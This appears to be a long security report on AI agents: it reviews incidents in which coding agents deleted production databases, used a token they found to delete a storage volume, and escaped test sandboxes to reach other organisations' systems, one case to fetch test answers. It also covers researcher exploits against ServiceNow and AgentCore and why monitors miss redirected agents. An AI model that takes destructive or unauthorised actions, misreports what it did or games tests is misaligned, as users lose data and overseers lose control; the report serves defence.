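Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software for its users. In July 2025, the agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production (live) database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. LatestLY reproduces posts about the incident by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The agent needed no stolen credential because Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, so a development agent could write to both. No control interrupted the deletion, and the damage was limited to that one database.

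The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but he tried anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

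A more complicated case followed at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates it to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The task concerned the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to Notebookcheck, the agent found a credential that didn't match and, without asking what to do, deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, to fix the problem.

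The agent had no credential for deleting the volume, so it searched for one. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived Railway token in a file on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one workspace, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. The agent used the token to send a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database, and Railway's servers carried it out as they would have for any deployment script.

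Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed all the volume's backups. Railway disputes the loss of the backups. Abdelwahab says the old programming interface only made them look unavailable to the customer, and that the company keeps separate disaster copies off site. Railway eventually recovered all the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A person who deleted the same volume through the website would have had 48 hours to cancel, and Railway has since extended that delay to requests from programs.

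A faster response could not have helped PocketOS. There was only one harmful operation, so even a response within one minute would have been too late. The delay that Railway added makes the operation reversible and gives people two days to notice it.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov (2026) treats the case as a lesson in the harm that unlimited rights can do. His title, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), comes from the agent's report to the developer. In another case, reported in September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*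 attributes the deletion to links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that follows such links while deleting will empty folders that nobody meant to touch. In October a television production reportedly lost a finished season after an agent with access to the production server wiped the edit, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

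Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, which suggests that the deletions above were not isolated events. However, Cyera sells data security products, and the count doesn't show how likely such damage is without the number of agents in use.

Engineers already knew most of the remedies in these cases. Separate test and production databases, narrow tokens and delayed deletion all predate language models. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they want developers to have stronger incentives to use them. Their companion report on agents lists least privilege first among its ten principles.

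### Demonstrations by security researchers

Attackers do play a part in the next two cases, but the attackers were researchers who reported what they found.

ServiceNow is a platform on which large companies handle support tickets, staff requests and much of their internal administration. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider with no account could take control of an AI agent on the platform. The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, began with two ordinary mistakes. ServiceNow had given every customer the same fixed secret for connecting outside programs to its chatbot. The chatbot then accepted an email address as proof of identity from any program that presented the secret, with no password or second check. Anyone who knew an administrator's address could therefore send messages as the administrator.

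AppOmni considers the risk from those two mistakes alone relatively small. An attacker could write to a support worker in the administrator's name and ask for a new account, but could not read the replies, which went to another address.

The flaw became far more serious because of an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers for managing records. One of the agent's tools could create a record in any table. Costello, posing as an administrator, asked the agent to create a new user and then give that user the administrator role. The second step required the new user's internal identifier, which Costello could not see, but the agent had it from the first step and filled it in.

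ServiceNow had set this tool to ask for confirmation before each change. The question went to the address that Costello could not read, so he waited about ten seconds and sent another message telling the agent to proceed, which it accepted. He did the same for the second change, reset the new account's password through the normal form and logged in with full control of the platform. The confirmation step gave no protection because the agent accepted approval from the person who had made the request.

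Few cases show so directly how much an agent adds to what an attacker can do alone. The stolen identity by itself let Costello send one-way messages to a help desk, but with the agent he became an administrator. He told TechInformed that an attacker's reach grows with the number of agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive actions. AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the published steps support it.

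ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week by changing the shared secrets and removing the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real company, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, lists exploitation as "none". The record also classes the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges.

The second demonstration concerns AgentCore, Amazon's toolkit for building agents on its cloud, AWS. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes how Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, attacked a function that lets an agent add Python libraries to the sandbox where it runs code. The function inserted the library's name into a command line. Garcia added a line break and a second command to the name, and the sandbox ran both commands.

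If a developer had attached a role to that sandbox, Garcia's command could read the role's temporary AWS credentials and use whatever permissions the role had. AWS attributed the flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden characters (*CVE-2026-12530*, 2026). Amazon's first repair checked the name's format more strictly but allowed almost anything inside square brackets, so Garcia put his command there. The second repair, in July 2026, made the system treat the whole name as plain text. AWS (2026) advised developers who could not upgrade against passing the function any text written by a model.

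An analyst quoted by Smith points out that the sandbox worked as designed throughout. This limits what can be concluded from the good result for DB-GPT's container. A container keeps hostile code away from the host's files, but if a developer has put a cloud credential inside, the code can use it to reach storage, databases or other services without touching the host. Whether an attacker gains anything then depends on the role's permissions.

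### Break-ins during tests

In July and August 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during safety and capability tests. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) summarises the disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to an internal test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, one of which had gone unnoticed for months, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. Meta reported a similar break-in by its Muse Spark 1.1 model on 5 August.

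These agents planned their own steps and did things their operators didn't want, but nobody had given them access to the systems they entered. They had to find a weakness first, as a human intruder would. The victims had never granted the agents any permissions, so removing permissions from the agents' accounts would not have helped. The cases are relevant to how well companies contain their tests, but they are poor evidence of what happens when a business connects an agent to its own email and payment systems.

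Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) recounts an incident as explained by WorkOS, which makes login software for other developers. A researcher was evaluating an agent built for security testing when it left its isolated environment and found an internal WorkOS sales tool. The first access was on 25 October. Five days later, the agent retrieved customer records in bulk. Staff noticed an unusual number of queries that same day, traced them and closed the tool to the public. The timing suggests that staff detected the agent because of the volume of its queries.

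### How the cases compare with the definition

None of these cases meets all four conditions for autonomy amplification. The table shows where the main ones fall short.

| Case | Type | Redirected | Already held its privileges | Several systems | Planned its own steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Real harm | By error | Yes | No | Yes |
| PocketOS | Real harm | By error | No | Arguably | Yes |
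| Claude Opus 5 deletion | Real harm | By error | Yes | No | Yes |
| ServiceNow | Demonstration | By an attacker | Arguably | No | Slightly |
| AgentCore | Demonstration | Not necessarily | Yes, if a role was attached | Depends on the role | No |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Real break-in | By error | No | Yes | Yes |
| WorkOS | Real break-in | By error | No | No | Yes |

PocketOS is the hardest case to classify, but it fits better under lateral movement. The agent was working on a developer's machine, found a token in a file there, and used it to act at a cloud provider. Nobody had given it the token for any task. One could argue that the agent held the token all along because it had permission to read the machine, but if every password an agent can find counts as its own, the second condition excludes very little.

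At ServiceNow, Costello, not the agent, broke access control, by posing as an administrator before the agent started. Everything then happened on one platform, and Costello specified the tables and fields, so the agent had little to plan. The AgentCore attack doesn't depend on the agent's planning at all, because the agent's software runs the attacker's command and the attacker can use the credentials directly.

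The Hermes test described earlier, in which a phishing message led an agent to email contract details to a stranger, is closer to the retailer's case than any of these. The agent had received both add-ons legitimately and used one to send out what it had read through the other. The match is still imperfect, because the attacker named the add-on to use and because reading and sending mail are barely separate systems.

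Businesses have connected agents to their systems for well over a year, and the publicly known losses came from clumsy deletions in a single place. This could reasonably suggest that the risk is mostly theoretical, but criminals may just not have tried to exploit it yet. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents, which suggests that they are interested but still at an early stage.

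Some harm may also go unreported because nobody notices it. Lemkin and Crane knew at once that something had gone wrong because their databases had disappeared, and WorkOS found its intruder through a surge of queries. An agent that reads a few hundred records with a valid login and sends them to a plausible address leaves the database intact and causes no surge, so a company could suffer that kind of loss without noticing. The public cases are good evidence that agents misuse the access they have and find access that nobody meant them to have, but they are weak evidence about how often agents have done unnoticed harm across several systems.

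## Why a redirected agent is hard to detect

A surge of queries exposed the agent at WorkOS, but the hypothetical retailer's agent would give no such sign, because the attack uses only the kinds of operation that agent normally performs.

Security teams usually look for intruders in logs, the records that systems keep of who did what and when. A detector is a program that examines those records and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two ways of building one. Signature detection compares activity with a list of behaviour known to be bad, while anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. The argument that detectors will struggle with a redirected agent runs as follows:

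1. The agent presents valid credentials, so its operations break no access rule.
2. Several people may use the agent through one account, so the logs don't show who asked for an operation.
3. Each operation looks normal, and only the sequence does harm.
4. The agent's normal work varies too much to give a stable baseline.
5. Several systems each hold a part of the record.
6. Harmful operations are so rare that nearly all alerts are false.
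7. The harm can be complete before anyone reviews an alert.
8. A company will therefore often learn of the misuse too late to prevent it.

Each premise describes a condition that takes away some of the evidence a detector could use. No single premise establishes that a redirected agent is hard to detect, and the argument depends on how much evidence is left when they are combined.

### Valid credentials and shared accounts

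A redirected agent need not leave the failed logins or refused requests that an intruder leaves by guessing passwords or trying forbidden files. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for checking agents' actions before they take effect, points out that monitoring tools record only an "API call". An analyst reading that record can't see that the agent is emailing customer data to an outside address just after reading the database.

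Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, make the point more exactly. They study attacks in which a hijacked agent rewrites its own memory, instructions or settings, as the retailer's agent does when it notes that the auditors expect a monthly list. Let *a* be a harmful change and *l* a legitimate one, and let π(*x*) be everything that a detector receives about an operation *x*, such as the account, the file and the size of the change. If

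π(*a*) = π(*l*)

then the detector must give both changes the same verdict, however sophisticated it is. So the difficulty comes from the detector's input. A detector that also received the text of the change, or the email that prompted it, might be able to separate the two.

The researchers paired 21 successful attacks with 21 harmless runs of the same tasks. In all 42 cases, the operating system's records correctly showed which file had changed and that the agent had written to it. An investigator could therefore establish from these records who had changed what, but not whether the change was the result of an attack.

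*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script with the same pattern of connections. The proposed detector distinguishes them because only the agent contacts a known language-model service. This helps to find agents that employees have installed without permission, but a redirected agent contacts the same service before and after the attack, so that contact doesn't reveal the redirection.

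Shared accounts also hide who requested the data. When the junior analyst gets tax records through a data agent, the database log lists the agent's account as the reader and omits the analyst. A company can fix this by recording more than one identity for each operation. Errico's specification distinguishes the person on whose behalf the agent acts, the service account it uses, and the particular agent and session.

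In a 2026 survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), 54.5% of respondents said their organisations required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule. Another 32.2% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently, and 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The survey covered 202 IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. It was sponsored by Cequence, which sells protection for agents.

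The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* reports a less favourable result, with most agents lacking distinct identities and inheriting existing permissions. The difference may be partly due to the questions asked, since a company can give an agent its own name in the logs and still let it use an employee's permissions. A separate identity, like an on-behalf-of token, shows which agent acted but not why, so it helps mainly after somebody suspects a problem.

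### Permitted operations that do harm together

Suppose a tax authority lets analysts see totals but never an individual's tax, and its database refuses any total that covers fewer than ten people. An analyst asks a data agent for two figures:

- Total tax from all regions: €48,210,000
- Total tax from all regions except Northmoor: €48,173,400

Northmoor has only one taxpayer. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives €36,600, which is what that person paid. The database would have refused a direct request for Northmoor's total, but it allowed these two requests because each covers thousands of people.

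The disclosure need not be intentional. An analyst might want both totals to check whether one region distorts the national figure, and the agent might print them side by side in a report. Wang and colleagues, whose experiments included attacks built from permitted queries, warn that ordinary access controls can miss this kind of cumulative leak. To catch it, a monitor would have to store the first query, compare it with the second, and detect that the two groups differ by one person.

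Errico proposes a memory of this kind for agents in general. The system records the user's original request, the data the agent has read and its earlier actions, and compares each new action with this record. It would stop the agent from sending an outside email after reading customers' personal details, even though company policy permits both actions. It would also allow a deletion that looks dangerous if the user had asked the agent to clean up test data. If the record didn't show whether an action should be allowed, the system would suspend it until a person or a further check settled the question. Errico specifies what such a system must do, but does not establish how often a real one would judge correctly.

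*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents each agent session as a graph, with a point for every tool call. Lines join consecutive calls, as well as calls where text returned by one appears in the arguments of another. If an agent read a file and then emailed its contents, the graph would connect the two steps.

Zavrak scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Detectors that received only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments scored about 0.64. When given the text of the arguments and responses, they scored above 0.89. These results support the premise that the operations look normal from outside, but they also suggest that the content of the operations often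 reveals the attack.

The evidence for tracking sequences is weaker than the study's design might suggest. The best score, 0.975, came from fairly simple classifiers that pooled the text of a session and ignored the links between calls. The main dataset may also be flawed, because its harmless sessions came from eight language models while its attacks all targeted one, GLM-4-Flash, so a detector could have improved its score by recognising the model. Zavrak found and removed another shortcut. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the score of a detector that used no text rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because it had memorised which tools each task used.

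### The lack of a stable baseline

A script that pays invoices every night does much the same thing each time, so a departure stands out. An agent chooses its own steps, and Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy increases.

Chen, Denis and colleagues evaluated several standard detectors on an agent doing coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance. They used 176 ordinary runs to train the detectors that learn what normal activity looks like. They then tested the detectors on 60 new ordinary runs and 55 attacks on the agent's own memory, instructions and settings.

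| Detector | What it flags | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual patterns of contact between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| CART | Suspicious changes, according to a trained decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

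(Totals below 55 and 60 count only the runs that the detector was able to judge.)

STIDE caught every attack, but it also flagged nearly everything else, including 26 of the 28 runs in which the agent had not changed its memory or settings, so its alerts would be almost useless to a security team. CART raised few false alarms, but it could judge fewer than half of the attacks, and it missed eight of the ones it could judge. Giving another detector a separate baseline for each kind of work reduced its false alarms from 10 to 7 in 60 runs and increased the number of attacks it caught from 19 to 20 out of 23. An agent with a narrower job seems somewhat easier to monitor, but the 60 runs were only 20 tasks performed three times each, so small differences may be due to chance.

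These attacks were also an especially hard case, because an agent constantly rewrites its memory. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied records of tool calls instead and found that a baseline can go out of date. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent sessions, then hid the names of more and more tools to simulate a company replacing its tools. One detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% when it knew every tool to 73.7% when it knew none. Training it with some tool names randomly hidden kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, so engineers can at least partly fix this weakness.

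The drop in performance was more lasting when the setting changed. Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed about as well as chance on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, with AUROC scores between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector that used the full text of each session reached 0.996 when the researchers trained it on AgentDojo itself. But almost every attack there contained one of five fixed phrases, so the detector had mostly learned to recognise the benchmark's wording.

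AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, does not use baselines. It gives a second language model the user's original request and a list of the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves some purpose other than the user's. It scored 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either collection, although Meta had already evaluated its prompt there, which may have inflated the score. The premise about baselines is therefore a good objection to anomaly detection but a much weaker one to monitors that use the request. The retailer's agent would still be hard to monitor this way because it works through incoming mail around the clock, often with no specific request to compare its actions with.

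### Records in several places

The retailer's mail server has a record of the attacker's message, the database has a record of the query for the largest customers, and the cloud provider has a record of the change that made a folder public. The file store and the payment system keep their own logs. An investigator would have to match entries from all five by time and account to see that they were part of one attack.

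A company can get around this with an agent because all the agent's operations pass through the program that runs its tool calls. That program can save each call with its arguments, its result and the text the model had received beforehand. For the retailer, this record would include the white text in the email. The detectors that Zavrak and Abbasi and colleagues tested depend on records of this sort. A company has no comparable record for an employee, who can read a message and act on it hours later without leaving any trace of the connection.

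Such a record is useful only if the agent can't alter it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) asks whether investigators can trust logs that an attacker has had a chance to tamper with. To prevent tampering, Chen, Denis and colleagues ran their monitoring under a separate account that the agent had no right to change. Errico asks for tamper-evident receipts, which would reveal any later alteration. A complete record would also contain every password and customer detail that entered the agent's context, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the original systems.

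Many companies cannot easily trace what their agents do. In the EMA survey, just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, and 47% lacked a reliable list of their agents. Zorz describes a separate survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

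Shared accounts and scattered logs are therefore faults in how companies install agents, and better engineering can correct them. But harmful operations are rare even when records are complete, which creates a separate detection problem.

### Why most alerts are false

At 10 operations a second, the retailer's agent performs 864,000 operations a day. For a round figure, take 1,000,000, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose a detector catches 99% of harmful operations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

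- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 = 9,999.9

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 834 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts, to check all the alerts from one agent's day of work.

Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 2000. The mistake of judging an alert by the detector's accuracy alone, without regard to how rare the event is, is called the base-rate fallacy. If *p* is the share of operations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

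share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. In the example, raising detection from 99% to 100% adds one true alert every ten days. To make half the alerts true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. He thought operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alerts were false, but he inferred this from studies of power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites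 measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

The number of alerts depends on whether the detector judges single operations or whole sessions. Suppose the retailer groups its million operations into 10,000 sessions of 100 each, and all ten harmful operations fall in one session. With the same error rates, a session-level detector produces about one true alert and 100 false ones a day. Only about 1% of the alerts are real, but one person could read them all in a working day. This is a practical reason to monitor sessions, even if the detector is no more accurate.

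Abbasi and colleagues examined published evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, so even a poor detector could appear to raise mostly true alerts. They recalculated the results to estimate how session detectors would perform at a company where 2% of sessions contain a successful hijack. A detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were true would be 11.7% if the company's harmless sessions were all routine and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

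AlignmentCheck did better on AgentDojo when the researchers ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, that means about two false alerts for each true one, which a security team could manage. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the same error rates would give about 43. The estimate is rough because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions, and the monitor performed considerably worse on AgentDrift.

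Detectors that almost never raise false alarms tend to miss more anomalies. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared detectors for security logs. The OpenSearch detector flagged none of 24 normal cases but missed 38 of 51 anomalies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, caught 45 anomalies and wrongly flagged two normal cases. These results are little guide to how either detector would perform at the retailer's scale, because 24 normal cases are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of one in 100 from one in 100,000.

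Another option is to let an AI system screen the alerts before a person reads them. The agent tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026) kept 97.1% of true alerts, more than experienced analysts usually keep, and rejected 73.4% of false ones, about as many as analysts reject. If it did equally well on the retailer's alerts, roughly 2,660 false ones would remain each day alongside nine or ten true ones. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to read, but nearly all of them would still be false. The agent was also tested on alerts about password guessing, unauthorised access and similar activity, where the evidence may be clearer.

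The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the company responds to it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports on a detector for agents that are about to leak information. Of the tool calls it flagged, 24% were real leaks, which is a good result if each flag only sends one call to a reviewer. But 59% of episodes contained at least one flag, so a company that stopped the agent at every flag would interrupt more than half of them. The share would have been about 69% if the false alarms had not tended to cluster in the same episodes.

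**Decoys** are records, files or credentials that a security team plants and that no legitimate task requires. Any use of one raises an alert. Because almost nobody has an honest reason to touch a decoy, *f* should be very low. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had been a decoy, using it would have alerted the company and deleted nothing.

Decoys work less well where agents handle data in bulk. A fake customer in the retailer's database would set off an alarm whenever the agent sorted the whole table for a sales report. Decoys also reveal only an agent that strays from its usual files, so they would not help if it misused the supplier records it opens every day. The expectation that decoys raise few false alarms is based on their design. Wang and colleagues mention traps and decoys among earlier defences for agents but give no figures for them.

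### Damage before anyone reviews an alert

Even a correct alert may come too late to stop an attack. Abbasi and colleagues and Zavrak both scored sessions only after they had ended. Zavrak recommends this approach for audits and investigations, not for blocking attacks as they happen.

Other designs intervene earlier. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's sequence of steps for faults such as endless loops, and halts the agent before its next step if it finds one. This could interrupt a long copying job, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted with one request. Errico's system checks each action before it takes effect and could have blocked that request, but every false alarm delays legitimate work.

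In the EMA survey, only 32.2% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. Seven of the 202 respondents said they most often learned of such actions from a customer or partner. Even a response within minutes may be too slow, because the retailer's agent could copy the whole customer database in just over three minutes.

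Nobody timed these responses, and the leaders' other answers suggest that they were optimistic. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% gave agents the least privilege their work required. In the same survey, agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations. Nearly 29% reported a measurable effect such as exposed data, disrupted operations or financial loss, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

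Respondents to another survey were less confident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) presents a study commissioned by Zenity, another company that sells security for agents. The study found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Business Wire reported that only 16% of respondents had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, while 44% had little or none. Both sponsors benefit if companies worry about their agents, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

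Late detection is still useful when an attack is continuing or a company can reverse its effects. If the retailer found the false instruction in its agent's memory after the first month, it could prevent every later delivery to the supposed auditors. Chen, Denis and colleagues restored an agent's files after all eight kinds of corruption they tested, using backups that the agent could not reach. Backups stored under the agent's own account did not survive an attack that also targeted them. A backup cannot recall a customer list that a stranger has already downloaded, so in that case late detection mainly helps the company decide whom to notify.

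## Capability minimisation: removing access a task does not need

A company may not catch a redirected agent in time, but it can limit beforehand what the agent is able to do. Capability minimisation means removing every tool, operation, data scope and credential that the agent's current task does not need. For example, the hypothetical retailer's agent needs the payment system for the weekly payment run, but not for sorting new mail.

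### Six levels of access

Suppose a supplier writes to ask when the retailer will pay an invoice. The retailer can narrow its agent's access for this task at six levels:

| Level | The agent's usual access | What this task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Every tool for all five systems | Tools for email and payment records |
| Permitted operations | Read, create, change and delete | Read a payment record and send a reply |
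| Arguments | Any recipient and any amount | The supplier's address on file |
| Data scope | All suppliers and 2 million customers | One supplier's invoices |
| Credential lifetime | A key that never expires | A token that expires after ten minutes |
| Data flow | Anything the agent has read may go into a message | Only the invoice number, amount and payment date may go into the reply |

Hiding tools is the simplest of these changes, and it prevents some mistakes as well as attacks. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools and a task that required only reading and writing files. The agent used the command line in four of ten runs. When Goel allowed it only the tools the task needed, it stayed within the task in all ten runs. Removing the command line made this nearly certain, so the four runs in which the agent chose a more powerful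 tool than it needed are more informative.

Access to a service usually includes many operations. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that searching support tickets, changing them and administering the ticket system carry different risks, so approving the service shouldn't mean approving every operation it offers. A service can also add operations after a company has approved it. For example, a connector that only reads data today may gain a write operation in its next update. OpenAI recommends blocking new operations until somebody has reviewed them.

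Even a single operation can do a lot of damage if nothing restricts its arguments. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a tool that accepts plain-language commands such as "clean old items". An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old, and the tool deletes them. A tool that accepted only a record number, and checked the record's date itself, would be harder to abuse. OpenAI suggests that the payment system enforce a maximum amount for payments.

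Short-lived credentials reduce the danger of tokens that people leave where an agent can find them. In OpenAI's scheme, starting a task creates a token tied to that task. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each covering one resource and one action. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had expired when the job it was created for ended, the deletion request would have failed. But ending a task does not necessarily cancel credentials already issued, so a security team has to stop the agent and revoke its access separately.

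These technical limits only approximate the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A rule that distinguished paying existing invoices from making new commitments would have stopped the renewal, provided someone had thought of the distinction beforehand.

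### Least privilege, least agency, sandboxes and filters

Capability minimisation builds on the 1975 principle of **least privilege**, but administrators usually apply that principle to an account once, based on everything the job may involve. The retailer's agent needs all five systems at some point in the week, so it could pass such a review and still have access to all five around the clock. Capability minimisation sets limits for each task or even each step. It also covers things that are not strictly privileges, such as whether a tool is visible to the model. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) also recommends setting permissions for each task.

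**Least agency** comes from OWASP, the security community behind the category of excessive agency. OWASP (2025) published a separate list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains least agency as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Pomaranski's *Excessive agency vs. least agency*, a post for the security vendor ThreatLocker, compares it with least privilege using the example of an agent that may send email. The agent can use that permission to send out meeting notes or to write a different message to everybody in the address book. Least privilege allows both because the agent holds the permission, whereas least agency calls for extra control over the mass mailing.

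Sources define "least agency" differently, though. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* defines it as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, which is close to capability minimisation. Under OWASP's definition, a company could apply least agency by making a person approve every payment, without removing any tools. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and paid less attention as the requests mounted. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable, but the loss of attention is a good reason to remove a dangerous tool where possible instead of asking for approval each time.

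A sandbox, such as the container in which DB-GPT runs its code, has the same aim as capability minimisation, but it cannot limit what the agent does at a service it is allowed to contact. Goel describes a coding agent in a well-isolated container that can start the company's release pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes software. The pipeline runs outside the container and holds the passwords for the live systems. If text in a code change redirects the agent, it can publish harmful software without leaving the container. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the agent's right to start the pipeline or restrict which releases it can start.

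**Filters**, often called guardrails, check a tool call after the model has chosen it. A filter has to detect that emailing a customer list is wrong in this case, even though the agent routinely sends emails. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) contrasts filters with capability minimisation, which determines whether the agent can attempt an action at all.

The difference is a little smaller than it sounds, because removing a tool also requires a check after the model's choice. A model can still write the name of a tool that is missing from its list, so the software that runs the calls has to refuse anything not on the list. But this check only compares a name with an existing list. It does not depend on the agent's reasons, so an attacker cannot defeat it with a persuasive message.

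### How Risk-Aware Causal Gating works

Iyer and Babu's method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, selects which tools the agent can see and call before each step. It builds on their earlier method, causal filtering, which shows the agent only the tools that bring the task closer to its goal. Causal filtering does not account for danger, so it will show both a tool that searches files and one that deletes them if both would advance the task. The new method also checks whether the agent is authorised to use a dangerous tool.

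An engineer first writes a **contract** for every tool. The contract contains a description, a cost and four items that determine when the tool appears:

- The facts that must hold before the tool can run. Sending an email requires a draft.
- The facts that hold afterwards, such as "email sent".
- A risk level. Reading and searching are low risk. Changes that the user can easily reverse, such as creating a draft or moving a file, are medium. An action is high risk if it is irreversible, visible to outsiders or moves money.
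- The authorisation facts that a medium- or high-risk tool needs, such as "recipient confirmed" for sending email or "payment confirmed" for a transfer.

The system keeps a set *s* of the facts established so far. If a tool requires the facts *R* and the authorisation facts *A*, the **admissibility rule** for medium- and high-risk tools is

*R* ⊆ *s* and *A* ⊆ *s*

In words, every required fact and every authorisation fact must already be in the set. A low-risk tool needs only the facts in *R*.

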